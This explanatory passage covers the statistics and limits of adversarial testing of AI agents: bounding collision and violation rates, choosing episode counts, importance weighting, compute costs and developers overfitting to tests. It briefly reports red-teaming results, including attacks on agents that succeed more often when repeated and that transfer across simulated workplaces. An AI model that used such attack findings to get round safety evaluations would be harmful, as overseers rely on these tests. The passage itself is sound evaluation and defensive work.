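Suppose the reference robot stops whenever the other robot comes near, and engineers can prove that no opponent can make it collide in more than 1% of episodes. Then about 11 of the 12 percentage points are avoidable. But if the reference robot delivers only 45% of its orders, the comparison does not show how many collisions the developer could prevent while keeping the robot useful.

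The patch appears to work almost perfectly against the old adversary, but against a new one the robot still collides in 8% of episodes, four times the limit. The improvement from 12% to 8% could be chance, and the patched robot delivers fewer orders.

### How to interpret a pass

Suppose the tester trains 20 adversaries and none causes a collision in its 300 episodes. Being 95% confident about all 20 together requires a stricter standard for each, which raises the upper limit on each adversary's collision rate from about 1% to about 2%. This result would only just satisfy the warehouse robot's constraint, and only for those 20 opponents.

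Running more episodes would give more precise results for those 20 adversaries but would not show whether another training run would find a weakness. The sample size for that question is the number of training runs. If each independent run has a chance $r$ of finding the weakness, all $k$ runs miss it with probability $(1-r)^k$. After 5 runs that all miss it, the 95% upper limit on $r$ is 45%, and after 20 it is still 14%. These limits apply only to the same training method with the same budget.

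Strict limits take far more episodes to test. To show that a violation happens less than once in 10,000 episodes against one opponent, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation. A typical humanoid in the study by Uesato and colleagues fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester sampling episodes at random would have needed over 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid was trained on.

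The $3/n$ rule bounds the chance that an episode has any violation, but some violations are more severe than others. After 300 episodes with zero safety cost, the bound is 0.01. If a single episode can add up to 25 to the safety cost, the expected cost per episode could still be as high as about 0.25.

Episodes are also not independent when an opponent learns from one to the next, so the tester should count each series of encounters as one trial, as Jain and colleagues did with their battles of up to 15 rounds. Even repeating the same attack can make it more likely to succeed. When CAISI tried each of five kinds of attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

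### Cost, realism and overfitting

A thorough search can require more computing than many developers have. Each of the experiments by Timbers and colleagues used about 132 specialised processors, and training an adversary against KataGo took a substantial fraction of the computing used to train KataGo. A small search is still worthwhile because it can reveal unsafe behaviour, though finding none doesn't show that the agent is safe. Some searches are also less demanding. The 945 Security Arena battles took about 104 hours of running time in total and at least 26,000 calls to the models.

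Deliberately searching for failures can also take far fewer test episodes than waiting for them to happen. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on failures from earlier, weaker versions of an agent, then used it to choose the most dangerous starting conditions for the final version. In the median case, this found a humanoid's fall in 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated car, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The method relies on the final agent failing in similar ways to its predecessors, so it could miss a new kind of failure.

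Another objection is that a trained adversary may find failures that no real opponent would cause. Timbers and colleagues accept that worst-case results matter less when outsiders have little opportunity to study an agent. Testers can address this objection by giving adversaries only the actions and information that real opponents would have, and by reporting results for several levels of access. But they should not assume that outsiders need detailed knowledge, because the attacks that CAISI developed in one simulated workplace also worked in three other settings.

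For hazards that do not adapt, Uesato and colleagues offer a way to turn deliberately difficult tests into a realistic failure rate. Let $p(x)$ be how often a starting condition $x$ occurs naturally, $q(x)$ how often the tester uses it, and $c_i$ be 1 if test $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i .$$

If a tester uses a dangerous condition 100 times as often as it occurs in practice, they count each failure there as one hundredth of a failure. This correction would be wrong for an adaptive opponent, which can control how often the dangerous condition occurs.

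Automated adversaries can also be less capable than real ones. Jain and colleagues point out that a language model may refuse to write some attacks that a human would try. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends competitions in which people attack real models and defences.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers will fit their agents to the test. Even if they never train against the test adversaries, this can happen when they keep choosing whichever version of the agent scores best. Developers can limit this by asking a separate team to keep some adversaries, and some methods of training them, secret until the final test. Training new adversaries for each version also helps, but it makes versions harder to compare, because the search for adversaries may have gone better for one version than for another. A fixed set is therefore also useful for checking whether a patch has brought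 back an old weakness.
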